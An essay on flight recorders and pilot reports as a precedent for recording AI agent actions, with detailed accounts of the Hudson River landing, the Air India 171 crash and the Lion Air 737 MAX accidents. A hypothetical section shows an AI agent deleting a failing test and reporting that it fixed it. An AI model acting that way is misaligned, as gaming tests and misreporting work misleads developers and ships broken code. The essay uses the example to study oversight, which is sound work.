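# Flight recorders and crew reports as a precedent for AI agent records

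## What aircraft and AI agents record about themselves

A flight recorder, often called a black box, is a crash-protected device that records information about a flight so that investigators can reconstruct it. Large airliners carry a flight data recorder (FDR), which stores measurements of the aircraft's motion, controls and systems, and a cockpit voice recorder (CVR), which stores speech, radio traffic and other cockpit sounds. Both normally run without any action by the pilots. If the pilots survive, investigators also have the crew account, which is what the pilots say or write about the flight.

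People who build and regulate AI agents now have a similar pair of records to consider. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or opening web pages. Software can log those actions automatically, and the agent can also describe its work in its own words. Several researchers, companies and laws propose black boxes or reporting schemes for agents, with aviation as the precedent. How useful that precedent is depends on what an automatic record and the operator's own account are each good for when both exist.

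### The flight data recorder

An FDR stores parameters, which are measured quantities such as airspeed or the position of a fuel switch. The current US rule for airlines, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists 91 of them. An airliner built after August 19, 2002 must record the first 88. Only Boeing 737s need the last three, which concern the yaw damper and the standby rudder valve. Older aircraft must record fewer, and some that date from before late 1991 need only the first 18. Thirty-one of the 88 are required only "when an information source is installed", so an airline doesn't have to add a sensor that the aircraft lacks. Many aircraft record far more than the rule requires. According to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a page by the US National Transportation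 Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, some FDRs can record more than 1,000 further items.

The list starts with time, altitude, airspeed and heading, then covers engine thrust, autopilot status, warnings and brake pressure. It has separate entries for the pilot's control inputs and the movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Grossi (2006), in *Aviation Recorder Overview*, connects this pairing with two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, after which the NTSB pressed for recordings of both. If only the surface position is recorded, an investigator who finds that the rudder was fully deflected cannot tell whether a pilot put it there.

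An automatic record doesn't depend on a pilot's memory or interests, but regulators still decide in advance which parameters it must include, and they don't all choose the same ones. For new aircraft types since 2023, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has added five parameters, including cabin pressure altitude and the position of the valve that meters fuel to the engine. The United States had not adopted these additions by August 2025, when the *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), by an advisory committee to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommended that it do so.

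The FDR must run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the last 25 hours of data. The recorder continuously replaces its oldest data with new data. The stored values mean little by themselves, so the US rule also requires the airline to keep the documentation needed to convert them into engineering units.

Recorders usually sit near the tail, which generally suffers the least damage in a crash. Under the current standard, the memory module must survive a deceleration of 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds, about the same as stopping from 270 knots within 45 centimetres, and a fire of 1,100 °C for 60 minutes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's fact sheet *Black box flight recorders*. The NTSB's page gives the older figure of 30 minutes for the fire. The FAA's *Flight Data Recorder Systems* (1995) proposed the longer test after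 fires had destroyed the contents of several recorders.

Recorders still fail. Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after its crew had reported smoke in the cockpit, and both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water. Grossi lists it among many investigations that lost data because the recorders lost electrical power. In another of his cases, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991 and the fire on the ground destroyed the FDR tape. The CVR survived, and the crew's remarks on it indicated a problem with a thrust reverser, the mechanism that turns an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. Nobody had designed the memory chips in the engine computers to survive a crash, but specialists moved them from the damaged computers to a laboratory unit and read out the fault messages. Those from the left engine concerned the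 faulty reverser and included values for altitude, airspeed and thrust.

### The cockpit voice recorder

The ATSB thinks "cockpit audio recorder" would be a better name than "cockpit voice recorder", since the device records all the sound in the cockpit. A microphone on the overhead panel between the pilots picks up engine noise, airflow, stall warnings, the landing gear going down, and the clicks of switches. Investigators can often use these sounds to work out engine speed, what systems failed, and when events happened.

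Informa Markets, a trade publisher, describes two such cases. After an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter crashed near Houston in 2019, investigators matched a click on the CVR to the sound of that aircraft's go-around switch, which commands the automatic systems to abandon a landing and climb. In 2008 a Learjet 60 with no FDR overran a runway in South Carolina. Investigators used a sound recording instead, calculating engine speed from the sound spectrum, and acceleration and ground speed from the rhythm of the tires crossing the grooves in the runway.

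The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) also captures speech, which can show what the crew intended, how the pilots shared the work, and whether they had noticed what their instruments displayed. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) makes this point in lengthening the recording loop for newly built aircraft from two hours to 25. Speech on a CVR differs from a crew account because pilots in flight talk in order to fly the aircraft. They know about the microphone, but they are not explaining events to an investigator, and they do not yet know how the flight will end.

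US law bars the NTSB from releasing any part of a cockpit voice recording. A committee that usually includes representatives of the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to the audio and writes a transcript. The NTSB publishes the relevant parts of the transcript at a set point in the investigation.

According to the ATSB, the FDR often shows what happened and the CVR often gives insight into why. This is roughly right, although the Learjet's CVR also supplied much of the "what", and an FDR that records how hard a pilot pushes or pulls the controls supplies some of the "why". Both recorders may miss a silent action, such as a pilot looking at the wrong display or reaching for a lever and stopping, because the FDR may have no parameter for it. For this reason the NTSB has long wanted cameras in the cockpit, and its *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that video would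 have been extremely helpful in establishing crew actions in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA's 2025 committee opposed requiring airlines to install cameras, citing privacy among its concerns. It also repeated a British study's warning, which applies well beyond cameras, that images are so compelling that investigators may not realise they have misread them, and that any single source of data needs checking against the others.

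### From foil and wire to tape

American regulators wanted a crash-proof recorder before anyone could supply one. They drafted a rule in the early 1940s and withdrew it in 1944, then issued another in 1947 and withdrew it a year later. A third rule, in 1957, stayed in place. It gave airlines until July 1958 to fit recorders to aircraft of more than 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet. The recorders had to plot altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time.

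The devices that met this rule scratched lines into metal foil. The foil advanced about six inches an hour, so the record of an entire accident often took up a tenth of an inch. Investigators read the scratches through a microscope and converted each displacement into units by hand, which was slow and left much to interpretation. The foil recorders were also unreliable. FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the 1987 rule that began phasing them out, cites a review of accident and incident files from the preceding years in which 37 recorders, or 48 percent, had at least one malfunctioning parameter. According to Grossi, investigators could at best determine from the early data what had happened, without much certainty about why.

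David Warren was a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratory in Melbourne when the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began to crash for unknown reasons. He had seen the Minifon, a pocket-sized dictation machine that recorded on steel wire, and wondered whether one could preserve what pilots said before a crash. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder* dates his invention to 1953, and eMelbourne's *Black Box Flight Recorder* states that he circulated a report on it in 1954. Grossi also dates the first practical crash-protected data recorder to 1953, so Warren's claim to be first rests on recording voice. His prototype held four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings.

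Few people in Australia wanted the flight recorder, though British officials were keener. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* quotes the Australian air force's prediction that it would yield "more expletives than explanations", and the pilots' federation declared that no plane would take off "with Big Brother listening". In June 1960 a Fokker F27 crashed at Mackay in Queensland and killed 29 people. The inquiry could not establish the cause and recommended recorders for all airliners. The government acted on this the following year. In the United States, a 1960 FAA study found that recording crew conversation was feasible despite the noise. Turbine-powered airliners had to carry a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) from July 1966, and large pressurised piston aircraft from January 1967. The tape held the last 30 minutes of sound.

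### What crews say and write

Crew accounts come in three main forms. One is an interview, or an equivalent written statement, in which a pilot answers to investigators after the event. eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed* requires each crew member who is physically able to set out the facts and circumstances of an accident "as they appear to him". Jordan's Civil Aviation Regulatory Commission uses its *Interviewee's Statement of Aircraft Accident/Incident* to ask witnesses to tell "in your own words what you saw and heard". Both documents call for a point of view, which is not included in any list of parameters.

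Pilots write faults in the logbook after landing so that mechanics can repair them and the next crew knows about them. An entry is usually a few words long, and the pilot often has no idea that anything serious has happened. The third form of record is the voluntary report, which a pilot files with a safety programme such as NASA's, usually with confidentiality and some protection from penalty. It can cover an event that damaged nothing and that no investigator would otherwise hear about.

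All three depend on what the pilot noticed, remembers and is willing to tell. That willingness depends partly on whoever collects the account, because a pilot who expects an answer to be used against him has a reason to say less. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Jordan's form repeats this at the top of the page, where witnesses can read it before they start writing. The FAA's 2025 committee also cites Annex 13 as the ground for protecting recorded data from misuse.

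### One run of an AI agent, recorded three ways

Suppose a developer's program has 42 automated tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. The test for refund totals fails, and the developer asks an AI agent to fix it.

The model at the centre of the agent cannot touch a file by itself. Software around it, the harness, passes it inputs, carries out the actions it requests and can record both. Each requested action, such as running a command or opening a web page, is a tool call. The harness writes the action log, which holds the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results. After the developer's request, the log for this run reads:

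| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 41 pass, 1 fails (refund should be 19.99, program gives 20.00) |
| 2 | Open the refund code | Contents of the file |
| 3 | Change how the code rounds | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | 39 pass, 3 fail (all for invoices) |
| 5 | Undo the change | File saved |
| 6 | Delete the refund test | Test deleted |
| 7 | Run the tests | 41 pass, 0 fail |

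Between these steps, the model works out what to do in text called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Just before step 6, the trace reads: "The new rounding breaks three invoice tests. The refund test is probably out of date. If I remove it, everything passes." The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, made up of the action log and, if it is kept, the reasoning trace.

The last record is the agent's own report, the model's account of its work to its user or developer, such as "I fixed the failing refund test, and all tests now pass."

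The second half of that sentence is true. The log shows what is wrong with the first half, because the number of tests fell from 42 to 41 and the refund code is unchanged, so customers will still get 20.00. Readers can establish this without interpreting the model's prose, but only if the log has the right entries. A harness that stored only the number of failures would show one, then three, then none, which looks like a repair.

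The log doesn't record why the agent deleted the test in step 6. It could be identical whether the agent thought the test was obsolete or wanted the quickest way to a clean result. The trace includes a reason, "probably out of date", but the same model wrote both the trace and the misleading report, and a reader can't tell from the log whether that reason influenced the deletion.

Suppose the agent had instead reported, "I deleted the refund test because it seems to follow a rounding rule you no longer use. Please check." The log would confirm the deletion but not whether the rule was still in use, so the developer would have to look that up or ask a colleague in accounts. But she would know which of the seven steps to check, and in a run of several thousand steps she might never have found it without being told.

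## US Airways 1549 and Air India 171: recordings with and without a surviving crew

Flight recorders are easiest to interpret when the pilots survive to describe the flight. On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 bound for Charlotte, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board, including the pilots, survived, five with serious injuries, and both recorders came out of the river in good condition.

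The recorders of Air India flight 171, which crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, also gave investigators exact data, but neither pilot survived. Both engines lost fuel after two cockpit switches changed position. Data from flight 1549 also show a fuel switch going off and on again in the last minutes of the flight, but nobody disputes why, because the pilot who moved it explained what he was doing.

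### Putting the records on one clock

*Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the NTSB's final report on flight 1549, illustrates the usual method, in which specialists first read out each recorder separately. The cockpit voice recorder held 30 minutes and 12 seconds of sound on four channels, one for each pilot's audio panel, one for the cockpit microphone and one for announcements to the cabin. The specialists also verified 178 parameters from the flight data recorder, covering the whole flight.

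The investigators then synchronised both recorders with the clock of the radar at Newark airport, because a remark on the voice recorder explains a movement on the data recorder only if the order of the two is certain. French investigators also analysed video from a camera on the roof of a Manhattan pier to establish where the aircraft touched the water.

After that, the team could compare events across the records. At 15:27:10 the captain said "birds". One second later the CVR recorded thumps and then a shudder. The FDR showed the aircraft at 2,818 feet above the ground at that moment and both engines slowing immediately afterwards. The left engine's fan dropped from 82 to 35 percent of its rated speed, and the right engine's from 82 to 15 percent.

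The radio recordings corrected a different kind of error. The captain's distress call begins with "mayday mayday mayday" on the CVR, but the controller never heard those words because another pilot was transmitting on the same frequency. The captain also gave the flight number as 1539, and the controller passed it on to the LaGuardia tower as 1529. An investigator with only the cockpit recording would have assumed that the controller received the whole message.

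Two radar sites recorded a string of unidentified objects across the aircraft's path ten seconds before the collision, but the birds never appeared on the controller's screen. The investigators established this by checking his recorded keyboard entries and replaying his display with the settings he had used, which filtered out weak, irregular returns. Someone looking only at the radar data could also have concluded that he had missed a warning, which is why data stored in a system is poor evidence of what its user could see.

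The comparison sometimes left a question open. Near the end of the recording, an automatic voice calls out the height above the water, and the NTSB had difficulty telling whether it said "fifty" or "thirty". The last height the FDR stored before the call was 33 feet.

### What the pilots knew and what they meant to do

The recorders showed that fuel had never stopped burning in either engine, which the pilots did not know. The birds had wrecked parts of the engine cores, and nothing the crew did could restore thrust. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, as his checklist instructed. From the pilots alone, investigators would have learned only that the engines did not restart. The FDR showed that the restart attempts could not have worked, and the NTSB recommended that engines be able to alert pilots to damage that makes recovery impossible.

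The investigators had to ask the pilots why they acted as they did. The table pairs four moments from the recorders with what the pilots later said about them.

| Time | On the recorders | In the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:28 | The captain calls for the checklist for losing both engines. | The first officer already had it out. He had just finished his training on the A320 and knew where to look. |
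| 15:28:05 | The captain tells the controller that they cannot return to LaGuardia. | A turn back would have been an "irrevocable choice", with nowhere else to land if they fell short. |
| 15:29:27 | The left engine's fuel goes off, and comes back on about 10 seconds later. | The first officer was trying to restart that engine, with little time left. |
| 15:30:17 | The captain decides to leave the wing flaps at position 2. | Position 3 would have added drag and hardly lowered the stall speed. He wanted enough energy left to level off above the water. |

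The third row concerns the engine master switch, which turns the fuel to an engine on and off. The A320's FDR did not record the switch's position, so the NTSB worked it out from the position of a fuel valve further down the line. The first officer switched the left engine off 76 seconds before the aircraft reached the water, while the engine's core was still turning at about 83 percent. The checklist calls for switching the engines off and on again to reset their computers. Without that context, the recorded values would suggest that a pilot had shut down the better of two failing engines at a critical moment. On the CVR, the first officer reads out the steps and reports "I put it back on". In his interview, he added that he had begun with the right engine because the left one still seemed to be producing some power.

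He was less reliable on timing. The checklist required waiting 30 seconds before switching an engine back on. He wasn't sure whether he had waited that long with the right engine, and he remembered only "a short delay" with the left. The FDR data show that the delay with the left engine was about 10 seconds.

The reasons in the right-hand column may be less reliable than they seem. They came from two men whose decisions had just saved everyone on board, and a decision can look more carefully reasoned afterwards than it was at the time. The CVR supports the explanation for choosing the river. Within a minute of the collision the captain said "we may end up in the Hudson", and soon afterwards he told the controller that he wasn't sure they could make any runway. For the flaps, the recording has only his answer, "no, let's stay at two". The NTSB could check whether his explanation made aerodynamic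 sense, but it had no independent way to check that he had thought of it in the cockpit.

Interviews also revealed controllers' mistaken assumptions. The departure controller did not tell the LaGuardia tower where the aircraft was because he believed the tower's screens still showed its label. The label had disappeared when the flight's details passed to another sector. The tower controllers thought the aircraft was further away and expected another call. No radar or radio recording could have revealed these beliefs, and the NTSB issued a safety recommendation about the problem.

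The CVR stopped when the aircraft hit the water, so most of what is known about the evacuation comes from the people who were there. The captain said he shouted the order to evacuate because the loss of electrical power had silenced the announcement system. According to Airbus, the system should still have worked. He may have been wrong about the system, or it may have failed in a way Airbus had not expected, and there was no recording to settle the question.

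### The captain's memory of his airspeed

The captain's account differed from the data most clearly on speed. An aircraft without thrust glides furthest at one airspeed, which the A320 marks with a green dot on the pilot's display. The captain told investigators that he had tried to hold this speed until he extended the flaps. He could not recall his exact speed after that, but he thought he had stayed "safely above" the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin before a stall.

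The FDR showed that the aircraft flew slower than green dot speed, which would have been about 223 knots. Between the loss of thrust and the extension of the flaps, its speed fell unevenly from about 220 knots to 180, and for most of the last minute of that period it was between 185 and 193. With the flaps out, the lowest speed with a proper margin was about 145 knots, and the aircraft touched the water at 125.

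A pilot normally slows down while levelling off to land, so the speed at touchdown is not decisive by itself. But Airbus simulated the last 300 feet of the flight and found that the aircraft was in its stall-protection mode from 150 feet down. In this mode, the flight computers limit how far the pilot can raise the nose. The captain pulled his control stick all the way back in the final seconds, and the computers reduced the effect.

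Nothing in the report suggests that the captain was lying. He admitted that he did not remember the exact speed, and within three and a half minutes he had been flying a powerless airliner towards a river, talking to a controller and looking for somewhere to land. The NTSB blamed task saturation, which means having more to do than he could attend to. It listed his "difficulty maintaining his intended airspeed" among the factors that contributed to the fuselage damage, along with poor industry training for water landings and a certification process that did not include checking whether pilots could achieve the required touchdown without engines.

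The finding that the captain flew more slowly than he intended required both the FDR data and his own account. The FDR recorded the aircraft's speed, but from that alone an investigator might have concluded that he had chosen to fly slowly.

### Testing the decision in a simulator

The investigators still had to ask whether the captain could have reached a runway. In April 2009 a group from the NTSB, Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French investigation bureau spent three days at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They programmed simulators with the aircraft's weight and balance and the wind and temperature on the day of the accident, and reproduced the flight up to the loss of thrust.

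Pilots flew 20 attempts to reach an airport from a point just before the engines failed. The group discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the remaining 15, the results depended on the runway:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The successful pilots had turned towards the airport immediately after the engines lost thrust. They also knew from a full briefing what was about to happen and what they would do. A real crew has to notice the failure, work out how bad it is and choose a destination. To allow for this, the group delayed the turn by 35 seconds in one attempt to reach LaGuardia's runway 13, which had the best record of the three, and the attempt failed.

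On this basis the NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. A single delayed run is weak evidence, and investigators could easily have flown more. But the delay was not excessive, since by the CVR's timing about 54 seconds passed between the collision and the captain's first statement that he could not return to LaGuardia. Even without any delay, well-prepared pilots had failed in seven of 15 attempts, and a failure over Manhattan would also have endangered people on the ground. Given these risks, the captain was right not to attempt a return, even if he could not be certain that it was impossible.

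News coverage could easily leave out the qualification about timing. On the day the NTSB adopted its report, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests had shown the captain "could have made it back safely" to LaGuardia. The same article quoted Airbus, which called a return "technically feasible" but agreed that the pilots had made the right decision.

The simulators also helped investigators assess whether the captain had hit the water harder than he should have. Airbus had certified the A320 for water landings on the assumption that it would descend onto the surface at half a degree. The accident aircraft came down at 3.4 degrees, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, pilots aiming for half a degree came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot did better, using a special technique of approaching fast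 and levelling off a few feet above the water. The captain's angle was near the steep end of the range for pilots who knew what was coming, so the NTSB criticised the certification as well as the flying.

### Air India 171: two switches and one exchange

On June 12, 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, crashed into a medical college hostel about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board, including both pilots, and 19 people on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a 15-page preliminary report a month later.

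Republic World's *One Year On, Final Answers Elusive* (2026) takes its timeline from that report. The aircraft left the ground at 13:38:39 and reached its top speed of 180 knots three seconds later. At about that point, the two engines' fuel control switches went from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and both engines lost power. The first engine's switch returned to RUN at 13:38:52, and the second's followed four seconds later. The first engine began to recover, while the second relit but did not regain enough speed. A pilot sent a mayday call at 13:39:05, and the flight data ended six seconds later.

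The AAIB also disclosed that the CVR recorded one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not. The bureau did not identify which pilot asked and which replied.

The Air India 171 data on the movement of the switches are better than what the NTSB had for flight 1549, where it had to infer the switch's position from a valve. But they don't establish why the switches' recorded state changed from RUN to CUTOFF. A pilot may have moved the switches on purpose or by mistake, or a fault in the aircraft may have produced the change without a pilot touching them. The one-second gap would fit a hand moving from one switch to the next, but it does not rule out an electrical fault that reached the two engines' circuits in turn.

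The cockpit exchange on Air India 171 leaves several explanations open. One pilot's question shows that he had realised the fuel was off and believed the other had done it. He may have seen a hand on the switches, or he may have inferred it from the failing engines. The other pilot's reply could be true, an honest mistake by someone who did not know what he had just done, or deliberately false. Investigators had much more evidence on flight 1549. A checklist called for the switch movement, the pilot who carried it out gave a running commentary, and they could ask him about it in an interview afterwards.

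Engineers may be able to settle part of the question. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) explains that the engine control units have their own memory, separate from the FDR, which might show where the cutoff command originated and whether the signals are consistent with someone moving the switches by hand. This is the newspaper's explanation, not an AAIB finding. If it is correct, the data could distinguish a pilot's action from an electrical fault, but not a deliberate action from a mistake. A cockpit camera would have the same limit, because video of a hand on a switch does not show what the pilot believed he was doing.

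### How one exchange became several stories

The AAIB's preliminary report said that the switches had "transitioned" from one position to the other, according to Changing Times' *Preliminary report into Air India crash raises questions about fuel control switches*. This wording leaves open whether anyone had moved them. The report offered no conclusions and blamed nobody, as the news agency AFP noted in Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025). But AFP also wrote that the switches "were moved", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that a person had moved them.

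The wording of the cockpit exchange changed even more as news outlets repeated it. Aviation News' *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds* quoted the question as "Why did he cut off?" and paraphrased the answer. The News Minute's *‘Why did you cut off fuel?’* quoted both the question and the answer and called them the pilots' last words, although Republic World's timeline places the mayday call later. In *Onderzoek naar crash Air India nadert eindfase*, from the Belgian site Flightlevel, one pilot asks the other why the switches are in the CUTOFF position. That is a different question, because a pilot could ask it without accusing anyone.

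Other readers of the same few pages reached different conclusions. Asianet Newsable described an "uncommanded" shutdown, possibly caused by a mechanical malfunction or an inadvertent action by the crew. SKYbrary's *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025*, an entry in an online library of aviation safety, called the disclosure of the CVR evidence incomplete, but still said it "confirms" that the origin was an action by one of the pilots. SKYbrary may be right, but the published exchange does not confirm its reading, because one of the two sentences is a denial.

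A transcript would let people test these readings. The NTSB printed one for the entire recording of flight 1549, so a reader can see what the pilots said before and after any remark and when they said it. For flight 171, the public has one exchange without the conversation around it. Republic World's timeline gives the time, to the second, when each switch returned to RUN, but not when the question was asked or answered. A question within a second of the cutoff would suggest that the pilot had seen the switches change. A gap of several seconds would make it more likely that he had looked down after the engines failed. The click of a switch would also help, if the CVR recorded one.

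Investigators have good reasons to hold back cockpit audio. Many countries protect it by law, and a preliminary report normally appears before the analysis is complete. But the AAIB caused trouble by releasing one exchange on its own. That exchange was its most dramatic evidence, and it cast suspicion on two pilots who could not respond. People had nothing else from the recording to compare it with, so they interpreted it to fit what they already suspected.

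By the first anniversary, two main theories were circulating. The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes them as a pilot's action, which Western media had been the first to report widely, and a catastrophic electrical or systems failure, which had support among Indian pilots, some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers. The AAIB complained about speculation. In June 2026 it repeated that the preliminary report was meant only to present early facts, not to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026).

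### What the pilots' federation and the families wanted

On November 29, 2026, the Federation of Indian Pilots wrote to the AAIB about an electrical fire on the same aircraft on January 9, 2022, because it wanted the investigation to look beyond the final flight. NDTV's *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था AI-171 वाला*, a report in Hindi based on photographs and pages from the aircraft's technical log, describes the incident. As the aircraft descended towards Frankfurt, the pilots received a warning about one of its electrical supply lines. They followed their checklist and landed safely. An engineer recorded that he had cleared the fault messages and signed the aircraft fit to fly. He then inspected the power panel and found a large switch with burned contacts and wiring. NDTV reports that the airline replaced the damaged panel that year.

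In a letter quoted in Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation wrote that the 2022 fire did not "necessarily" cause or contribute to the crash. It asked the AAIB to find out whether the underlying fault had been identified and removed before the aircraft returned to service, and whether the earlier defects had anything in common with the systems now under investigation. It also asked for independent specialists to review the aircraft's complete technical history.

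The federation's request is reasonable whichever theory is right. The fire happened long before the 25 hours of flight that an FDR must cover, and the evidence for it is in a logbook and on someone's phone. But a burned panel that the airline replaced in 2022 is weak evidence about two fuel switches in 2025 unless someone can connect them, and the federation did not do so in its letter.

According to Gajara in *AI-171 Crash*, the federation had also opposed the release of an interim report because it feared the report would cause confusion. That fear is understandable given what had happened to the preliminary report. But withholding a partial account leaves the public with the earlier one, and by then people had been arguing over the same exchange for almost a year.

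The federation and the Air India captain's father were among those who asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. According to Flightlevel, the father believed that the Indian authorities suspected his son of shutting off the engines. Unlike the captain of flight 1549, who could explain to investigators why he had flown as he did, the Air India captain had died and could not tell them what he had meant to do.

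### The official position in December 2026

International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and for a public statement on each anniversary if it isn't ready. India's Supreme Court ordered the AAIB in February 2026 to finish within three weeks, but the deadline passed without a report, according to Financial Express. In April the court dismissed a petition to release the technical data behind the preliminary report, so outsiders could not check the AAIB's summary against the measurements.

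On the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB said it was still analysing the evidence from the recorders, engines, aircraft systems and maintenance records together. It promised a final report after the remaining tests and an international review, as reported by Patel (2026) in *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review*. It did not explain why the switches had changed position. Specialists in the United States were still examining the engines, which officials gave as one reason for the delay.

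On November 18, 2026, the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the inquiry was at its "fag end", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ahmedabad Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). The court allowed two more weeks, according to IANS's *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion* (2026). At the start of December, the AAIB had not published its final report or set a date for it, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026), and there was no official finding on whether a pilot had moved the switches.

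## Lion Air 043 and 610: what the crew's written report left out

Unlike the Air India pilots, the captain of Lion Air flight 043 survived to report what had gone wrong. He landed his Boeing 737 MAX 8 safely in Jakarta on the evening of October 28, 2018, and described the problems in the maintenance log. His entry was accurate, but it left out that a stall warning had lasted the whole flight and that his crew had used switches to stop the aircraft from repeatedly lowering its nose. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed. The next morning the aircraft took off as flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

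### A sensor that read 21 degrees too high

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings first disappeared on October 26, on a flight from Tianjin in China, and disappeared again on three later flights. On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if the angle becomes too large. The 737 MAX measures it with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage.

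The replacement sensor was a used part from a repair shop in Florida, and it read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators found that one wrongly set switch on the shop's test instrument could have introduced such an error without anyone noticing. The engineer in Denpasar could have caught it during the installation test, which consists of moving the vane to three positions and reading the angles from a computer. He did not record the readings. When investigators ran the same test on another 737 MAX with a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees off, the error was obvious.

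The engineer gave the investigators photographs that were supposed to show the captain's display after the replacement and the test readings. But the clock on the display showed a time before the new sensor reached Denpasar, and the test readings came from a different aircraft.

One bad sensor could cause several faults that seemed separate. Its signal went to a computer that operates the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also went to a unit that calculates airspeed and altitude, and from there to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was new on the 737 MAX. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used the sensor on only one side. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches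 on their control columns, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

### What happened on flight 043 and what the captain wrote

The left stick shaker was active throughout flight 043. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the automatic trim repeatedly pushed the nose down and they trimmed it back up. At about 10,000 feet they turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches between their seats. When they turned it back on at about 17,000 feet, the nose-down commands resumed, and they turned it off again. For the rest of the flight they adjusted the trim by turning a wheel by hand.

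The captain had also found that the faulty instruments were his own. Claims Journal (2018) reported that he handed control to the first officer, and they continued to Jakarta. The table compares the data with his log entry, in which IAS means indicated airspeed and ALT means altitude.

| What happened | Flight data recorder | Maintenance log |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differed | By about 15 knots and 1,000 feet on average | "IAS and ALT Disagree shown after take-off" |
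| A light warned of a fault in the system that sets how heavy the controls feel | Only a general caution signal | "FEEL DIFF PRESS light illuminated" |
| The left stick shaker was active | For the entire flight | Not mentioned |
| The automatic trim pushed the nose down | Repeatedly, until the pilots cut it off | Not mentioned |
| The pilots used the cutout switches | Inferred from trim commands that no longer moved the stabiliser | Not mentioned |
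| The two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed | By about 21 degrees | Not mentioned |

The log was more informative than the FDR about one thing, the FEEL DIFF PRESS light, which the FDR had no parameter for. An investigator with only the FDR data would have known that some caution had come on, but not which one.

The captain also filed a report in the airline's electronic safety system. It described unreliable airspeed and the handover to the first officer, followed by "Continue NNC of Airspeed Unreliable and ALT disagree". NNC stands for non-normal checklist, the written procedure for a fault. This report did mention the trim, which he thought was running in the wrong direction because of the difference in speed readings, but it left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches.

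### The night in Jakarta

Flight 043 arrived at 22:56. The engineer on duty looked up the altitude disagreement in Boeing's troubleshooting manual and flushed the modules that convert outside air pressure into signals for the captain's instruments. He cleaned an electrical connector on the computer that sets how heavy the controls feel, to address the warning light. Both systems passed their tests, and he released the aircraft at 02:30.

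These were sensible responses to what the captain had written, but they could not correct the fault. The air pressure modules were not the cause, and an automatic check could not easily catch the sensor's wrong signal because it otherwise looked valid. The FDR shows no failure message from the left air data unit on either flight. Boeing's procedure for an airspeed disagreement ranked the angle-of-attack sensor fifth in likelihood among six things to repair or replace, and called for looking at the sensor rather than measuring its angle. KNKT concluded that only the tasks for an angle-of-attack disagreement could have fixed the problem.

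If the captain had mentioned the stick shaker, the engineer would have had reason to check the stall warning system, which takes its angle reading from that sensor. The engineer might still have missed the fault, but a stall warning lasting an entire flight would have been much harder to dismiss than two displays that disagreed. He also had good reason to suspect the sensor, because the engineer in Denpasar had written in the same log that he intended to replace it, and the new trouble appeared on the first flight after that repair.

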